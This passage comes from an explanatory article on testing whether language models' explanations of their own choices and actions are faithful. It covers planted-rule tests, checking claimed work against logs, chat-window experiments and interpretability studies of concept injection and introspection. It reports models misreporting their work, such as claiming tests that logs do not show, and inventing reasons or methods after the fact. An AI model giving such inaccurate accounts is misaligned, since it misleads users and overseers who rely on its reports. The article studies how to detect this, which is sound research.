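The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but misleading. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when Hong and Roth added background facts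 to the new questions, but fell from 56% to 54% when they had GPT-3.5 write the questions.

Hong and Roth ran the same test with two models as predictors. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with models is therefore poor evidence that people will benefit.

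### Planting a reason or a rule

The tests so far require the tester to work out what influenced the model. In a planted test, the tester already knows, because they supplied the influence. Shkolnikov's models repeated a planted reason correctly, but they could read it in their instructions.

For the novelist's request, a tester could add an instruction to prefer titles that begin with "The". If the model then chooses *The Salt Road* far more often, the instruction has affected its choice, and the tester can ask why it chose that title. If the model mentions only that the title is memorable, its explanation omits the main cause. An odd preference like this works better than a sensible one because a model that is guessing at its reasons would rarely mention it. The tester should also ask for reasons without the added instruction, to see how often the model gives that reason anyway. The instruction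 must not tell the model to keep the preference secret, since a false explanation could then be concealment rather than confabulation.

Many earlier studies planted a misleading hint about the answer and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. This tests the explanation only when the hint affects the model's choice. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow such hints less often, so these tests have fewer usable cases.

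In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested whether models could state a rule they had been shown only through examples. They labelled short lists of words as true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the list contained "lizard", and asked models to label new lists and then state the rule. On the three rules that each model followed best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time and GPT-3 7% of the time.

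The researchers then trained GPT-3 until it followed ten rules with over 90% accuracy, even on lists designed to trick it. It never stated the correct rule in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never did so for seven of the ten rules. But when the trained model only had to choose between two possible rules, it did better than chance on about half of the rules. A model that can't put a rule into words may still have some information about it.

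GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from the examples, as a person could, because they were still in the prompt when it stated the rule. This is a simpler explanation of its success than self-knowledge. Perfect labelling also doesn't prove that a model follows the intended rule. Sherburn and colleagues point out that it might instead be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appears in the tests.

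### Checking a claim against a log

When a model describes its actions, a log is better evidence than repeated questions. The tester checks the log for each action the model reports, such as opening a file, running a test or sending a message. If the model claims to have tested 12 modules and the log shows tests on nine, three of the claims have no support. The tester also looks for logged actions that the model left out, such as deleting a file.

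The software has to write the log, because a log written by the model is just another report from the model. The log also has to cover everything the model could have done. If it leaves out the work of subagents, a missing entry is only weak evidence that an action didn't happen. A matching entry can show that the model opened a file, but not why it did so or whether it took account of the contents.

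A single false report may also result from chance in sampling. Shkolnikov gave two models an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. For most questions of this kind, his sampling settings excluded the less likely answer. The false answer remained possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. Some were false even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Asking for the report several times shows whether the error is typical, but even an atypical error misleads anyone who relies on it.

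### What someone with only a chat window can do

Most of these tests have a version that users can run in an ordinary chatbot. Turning off any memory feature and custom instructions first prevents them from carrying information from one chat to another.

1. **Get a claim that can fail.** Ask which detail of the request mattered most, and what small change to it would have led to a different answer. "I weighed tone and fit" would suit almost any output. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who want developers to train models to be consistent, warn of a similar problem: a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving overcautious, unhelpful answers.
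2. **For a choice you can't see, regenerate the answer.** Ask the model what it chose, then use the regenerate button ten times without adding anything to the conversation.
3. **For a reason, change the request.** In new chats, send the original request five times. Send it five more times with the cited detail changed, and another five with a different detail changed by a similar amount.
4. **Ask for an outsider's explanation.** Paste the request and the output into a new chat, attribute the output to someone else, and ask for the likely reason.
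5. **For work the model claims to have done, check the result.** Open the file or link, or redo part of the calculation.

Five runs of each kind are enough to detect a large effect. If changing the cited detail alters the output in all five runs and changing the other detail alters it in none, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 250 tries. A difference of four runs against one would occur by chance about once in ten.

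| Result | What it justifies believing |
|---|---|
| Regenerated answers name different secrets | The conversation had not fixed one choice, and the model made up the one it named when asked |
| All ten answers name the same secret | The model had a stored choice or a strong leaning, and this test can't tell which |
| The original request gives different outputs | The decision was close, so a reason can explain why an option was likely but not why it won |
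| The output changes with the cited detail and rarely otherwise | The detail matters for requests like this one |
| The output changes about as often with either detail | There is no good evidence for the stated reason |
| An outsider gives the same reasons | The model could have written the explanation from the text alone, though it may still be true |
| The file, link or calculation doesn't support the claim | The work needs doing again, whatever the reason for the false claim |

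If the output stays the same when the user changes the cited detail, a second detail may be keeping it the same. The user can ask the model what else influenced the output and change both details together. If the output still doesn't change, the explanation has failed a fair test. If it does, the user can change the second detail alone to check whether it may have been responsible by itself.

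## Comparing stated intentions with the model's internal state

A chat user can only change a model's input and compare the outputs. Researchers who run the model themselves can also record its activations, the numbers it computes for each token, and check whether a plan the model reports was present in them before it acted. They can then change the activations without changing the text and see whether the report changes.

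### Reading and altering activations

A model processes each token in a series of steps called layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for that token, and the list from the last layer determines the scores for the next token. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, describes a simple way to find them. To get the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words:

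v_bread = h_bread − average of h_w over other words w.

Suppose the list had three numbers instead of thousands, and was (5, 1, 4) for bread and (2, 1, 3) on average for other words. The difference, (3, 0, 1), is the concept vector for bread. To inject the concept, a researcher adds this vector to the model's activations h during some other task, with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv.

At strength 2, activations of (1, 2, 2) become (7, 2, 4). The transcript stays the same, so nobody can tell from reading it that the activations changed.

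Researchers can also look for a concept without adding it. They can measure how closely the activations line up with the concept vector, or use the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. Finding a concept this way doesn't prove that the model used it, just as a word in a request may have no effect on the answer. Researchers get better evidence by adding or removing the concept and checking whether the output changes.

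### A real plan and an invented method

Two findings that Anthropic published in 2025 about Claude 3.5 Haiku show that comparing a model's stated intentions with its internal state can give very different results. In one, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers found the concept of a rabbit in the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed that concept, the model ended the line with "habit". When they injected "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to that word.

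If the model had said at the line break that it was aiming for "rabbit", the statement would have been true. The statement could also have come from the plan itself, because later steps can read the activations stored at the line break. The researchers didn't ask the model what it was aiming for, so the experiment shows that the model had a plan to report but not that it would have reported it. The experiment also doesn't undermine the argument about the secret number, because every run with the same first line reaches the line break with the same plan.

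Smaller models may not plan in this way. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the intervention on open models and got a similar pattern of effects, but none of its probes detected the planned word at the line break. It recommends searching models with more than 2.6 billion parameters, which suggests that its largest models were too small to settle the question.

The other finding was that the model added 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how the model had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

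That method correctly justifies the answer 95, but it does not describe how the model did the sum. We would expect this mismatch if the model had learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, since its training text contains many explanations of carrying and none of the two routes it uses. Lindsey cites the case as an example of an inaccurate self-report.

If a model described its plan for a rhyme and its method for adding two numbers, the two descriptions would sound equally believable. Only the model's activations show that it did plan the rhyme but didn't use the addition method it described.

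### How a model decides whether it meant to say something

Lindsey's prefill experiment tests what a model bases its claims about its intentions on. The researcher shows the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind. Before the model can answer, the researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its response. In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude typically replies that it was an accident, which is correct.

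The researcher then reruns the conversation, this time injecting the concept of bread into the model's activations while it processes the original sentence. The text is identical, and "bread" is still a prefill that the model did not write, but the model now more often accepts the word as intended.

Lindsey did this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. To test whether any disturbance would reduce the denials, Lindsey also injected the concept of a random word. The matching concept reduced them more. Injecting the matching concept after the prefill, during the question about intent, did not produce the same effect, so the concept had to be in place before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models tested showed it to some degree.

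A model could check its intentions by rereading the sentence and working out what it would probably have said, or by looking back at the prediction it computed when it first read the sentence. Rereading would lead to the same answer in both versions of the conversation, so a model that used only the text would have denied intending "bread" both times. The model's answer changed, which shows that the check draws on earlier activations.

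It is less clear whether those activations amount to an intention. The injection altered how the model represented the sentence itself. A model that worked out its answer afresh would also read the altered activations, and "bread" might now be a natural response to the sentence. To check that the injection hadn't overwritten the text, Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence. But a model can copy a sentence correctly and still make different associations with it. Lindsey accepts that there are many possibilities between rereading the text and consulting a stored prediction.

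When the model accepts the word, it usually explains why the word came to mind. In one of Lindsey's examples, the model confidently gives a plausible explanation. In the "bread" example, it offers an explanation, recognises that it is bizarre and backs away from it.

The model's claim of intent changes when its activations change, so the claim at least partly passes the causal test. The accompanying explanation is still invented, because it describes the word as following from the sentence when the concept actually came from the researcher. The model has no record of how "bread" got into its earlier activations, so it produces a likely explanation. Text-only versions of the choice-blindness experiment can't separate the claim from the explanation, because they change only what the user tells the model about its choice.

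*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) extends the method to six open reasoning models asked to write a haiku. The researchers recorded each model's activations as it prepared to write about one topic, then injected those activations while it was handling a request for a different topic. The models made up support for a false belief about what the user had requested.

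### Noticing an injected concept

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and the model answered yes and named the right concept before that concept had appeared in its own writing. Without this last condition, a model could succeed by noticing that it kept mentioning the sea and inferring that someone had injected "ocean".

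At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models produced no false alarms in 100 trials. That result is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

Most trials failed. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model replied that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the model talked about the concept instead of answering the question, or produced garbled text. Even in successful trials, only the detection and the name of the concept can be checked. For example, Claude described one injected concept as "overly intense", which Lindsey regards as a possible embellishment.

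The low rate of false alarms also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and in 42% with one. A "yes" is weak evidence of an injection here, because it is only about twice as likely with one as without. Only 2 of the 50 replies after an injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

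To test whether injecting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. But *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the experiment in open models, argues that injections change how uncertain the model is, and that an uncertain model is more likely to give an answer it would otherwise rule out. This would hardly affect questions with an obvious answer.

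Attempts to repeat the experiment on other models have given very different results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but other researchers got higher detection rates from the 70-billion-parameter version than Lindsey did from Claude.

### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They fixed the wording of the first exchange in advance, so the model couldn't infer the injected concept from its own writing. They injected the concept only while the model processed that exchange, and switched the injection off before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only from the values stored in the key-value cache.

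The researchers measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling answers. For a plain question about whether someone had injected a concept, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The table compares their results with Lindsey's.

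| Model and prompt | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, told about possible injections | About 20%, with the right concept named | 0 of 100 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked if anything is unusual | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen 32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 32B, with an explanation of how introspection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The model's answers to the plain question showed little of what it could do. Using the logit lens, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that after an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. So the model may have information about the injection even when the sampled answer is "no".

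The model could also partly identify the concept. When the researchers gave it a list of nine concepts, its answers carried up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the right one every time. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between three equally likely concepts. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

The explanation in the document doesn't fully account for the improvement. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed especially prominent, without mentioning a possible cause, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than any real document, raising accuracy from 68% to 84%. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. When they falsely told the model that someone had retrained its weights, it did about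 as well as when they correctly described an injection. They conclude that the model can't tell exactly what kind of change they made.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the document had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy below 50% means that an injection made the model less likely to say yes, here by about 24 percentage points. The model's answers still depended on whether there was an injection, but in the wrong direction.

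Uncertainty may also explain part of the effect in Qwen. Injections barely changed its answers to easy factual questions, but they shifted its answers to questions many people get wrong, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than its answers about injections. But uncertainty alone can't explain how the model identified particular concepts, and random noise of the same size as the injections had almost no effect on its answers.

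### Privileged access and second-order computation

Privileged access is one of two conditions that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets for introspection in a strong sense. It means that the report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, similarly defines introspection as a process that yields more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. The temperature estimates that Comșa and Shanahan accept as introspection don't qualify.

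Some earlier evidence for introspection does not meet this condition. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by stating that the capital of France was Rome. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level from worked examples. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on only the pair of names, such as France and Rome. These were right 48% to 57% of the time, so the models could have succeeded without any information about their own activations.

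Concept injection satisfies the first condition, as Singh and colleagues accept, because the input is the same with and without an injection. Their objection concerns the second condition, second-order computation, which requires the report to come from an internal state about another internal state, such as "my normal activity has been altered". In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers become unusually large could be highly accurate without representing anything about the model's activity.

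To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it, but the activations are unchanged. When the only choices were an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injection in these trials as well. The researchers then added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed close to chance with the three choices and favoured the injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

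The test with two choices is a little unfair, because a prompt about an obsession does change the model's activations, and "no injection" may seem the worse of the two answers. The test with three choices is fairer, but its result is hard to interpret, because a model could get these trials right just by reading the sentence about the obsession in the prompt. A model that fails even at this may not have understood the question, in which case its answers are weak evidence of what it can detect internally. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be able to introspect, but that success in the original test doesn't show it, because a general sensitivity to anything odd would produce the same answers.

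This objection applies less to the prefill experiment. A general sense that something was odd should not make a model more willing to accept "bread" as its own word, and the matching concept had more effect than a random one. The experiment still doesn't meet the second condition, because a circuit that compares a word with an earlier prediction could produce the result without representing that prediction as the model's own intention.

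Singh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that bears more directly on reasons. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, such as which flat to buy, for 100 imaginary people, using random weights for five features. The training examples showed only the choices. When the models later reported how much each feature mattered, in separate conversations, their reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. For models without the training, the correlation was close to zero, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The models may have learned facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later, without observing any decision. Their reports would still be true descriptions of what usually influences them, which would help a user who asks for a reason.

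### Where the sides agree and what would separate them

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Lindsey states that failure is the norm, that a simple detector of unusual activity could explain the results, and that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also make no claim about second-order monitoring. Singh and colleagues accept that injections can affect reports by an internal route. The two sides still disagree about whether this counts as introspection and how much it implies about states that nobody has injected.

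In *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined whether models deny having mental states because they were trained to, which could hide a real ability to introspect, and how much of the evidence other explanations could account for. Shiller concluded that the results are "fairly messy" and that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, but left the question open. Only developers can run these tests on the models that are the strongest candidates for having this ability, so Shiller thinks it is up to those developers to show that their models are different.

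The most useful next step would be to run Singh and colleagues' three-choice test on a recent Claude model, which only Anthropic can do. If Claude reliably distinguished injections from manipulated prompts, a general sensitivity to oddness could no longer explain its answers. If it confused them as Llama did, the 20% detection rate would be much less impressive.

Success would still not settle whether the second condition holds, because a model might recognise some side effect of injections. To test whether the model is responding to unusually large activations rather than to the injection itself, Singh and colleagues suggest making the activations large without an injection, or injecting a concept without making them large, and checking which of the two changes the model's report. They also expect a real monitor to work for different kinds of disturbance and to affect other behaviour, for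 example by making the model hedge when its processing has gone wrong.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) made a start on this comparison by testing whether a model could locate a change in its own activations. The researchers kept the text the same, altered the activations at one position, and asked the model to name that position or say that nothing had been altered. They found internal components that influence whether the model reports a change, and others that influence which position it names. A general signal that something had changed wouldn't be enough to name the right position, but a separate detector at each position might be.

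### Whether an internal method can flag an invented reason

No one has shown that these methods can flag an invented reason in ordinary use. In every test above, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put it there. When a chatbot explains why it recommended a restaurant, nobody has a known answer to compare the explanation with. The tests also use single concepts like bread or justice, whereas a reason is a claim about cause, such as "I chose it because it is quiet". Running the tests also requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't give to ordinary users.

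Anthropic's research of July 2026 makes the reading easier. As Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, explains, it introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which shows the words that a model's middle layers are tending towards, including words it never writes. The tool is based on a table of numbers, J, in which

J_ij = ∂(tendency to produce token i) / ∂(activation j).

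Each entry in the lens's table shows how much a small change in one activation changes the model's tendency to produce one token. The lens uses the table to translate the activations at a given moment into a list of likely words. Anthropic compares the contents of that list, the "J-space", with a working memory. Researchers could use the lens to check for a plan like "rabbit" without preparing a concept vector for every word the model might have had in mind.

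The list of words that the lens produces doesn't show what caused the recommendation. If "quiet" appears in the J-space beforehand, the stated reason becomes more believable, though the concept may not have influenced the choice. If it doesn't appear, the model may still have used the information in a form that the lens doesn't translate into that word.

Follow-up studies also show that a concept can control what a model writes without the model detecting anything unusual. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) replaced a concept that a model called Huginn was about to mention, and the replacement was among Huginn's five most likely words in 124 of 126 cases. When the paper injected 97 concepts unrelated to Huginn's task and asked about them, none was among its hundred most likely words. But in another model, Ouro, the injected concept was the most likely word in 31% of cases.

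A test can hide this difference by supplying part of the answer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used a prefill stating that the model had detected an injected thought, and left the model to name the concept. The two models named the right concept in 49 of 101 and 93 of 99 cases. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that either model would have noticed the injection by itself, since they had written the claim of detection into the prefill.

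Researchers could examine a single important decision by reading the model's activations and then changing them. Suppose the novelist's model chose *The Salt Road*, and its stated reason is that the title suggests a journey. Researchers could look for the concept of a journey in the activations just before the letter B, remove it, and recalculate the probabilities. If the probability of B fell from 45% to 20%, the concept would have contributed to it. If it stayed at 45%, the stated reason would probably be invented, unless another concept had taken over the same role. They would also need to test the effect of removing a few unrelated concepts, since any disturbance might lower the probability. Even a complete reading of the activations could explain only the 45% probability, not the random draw that selected B.
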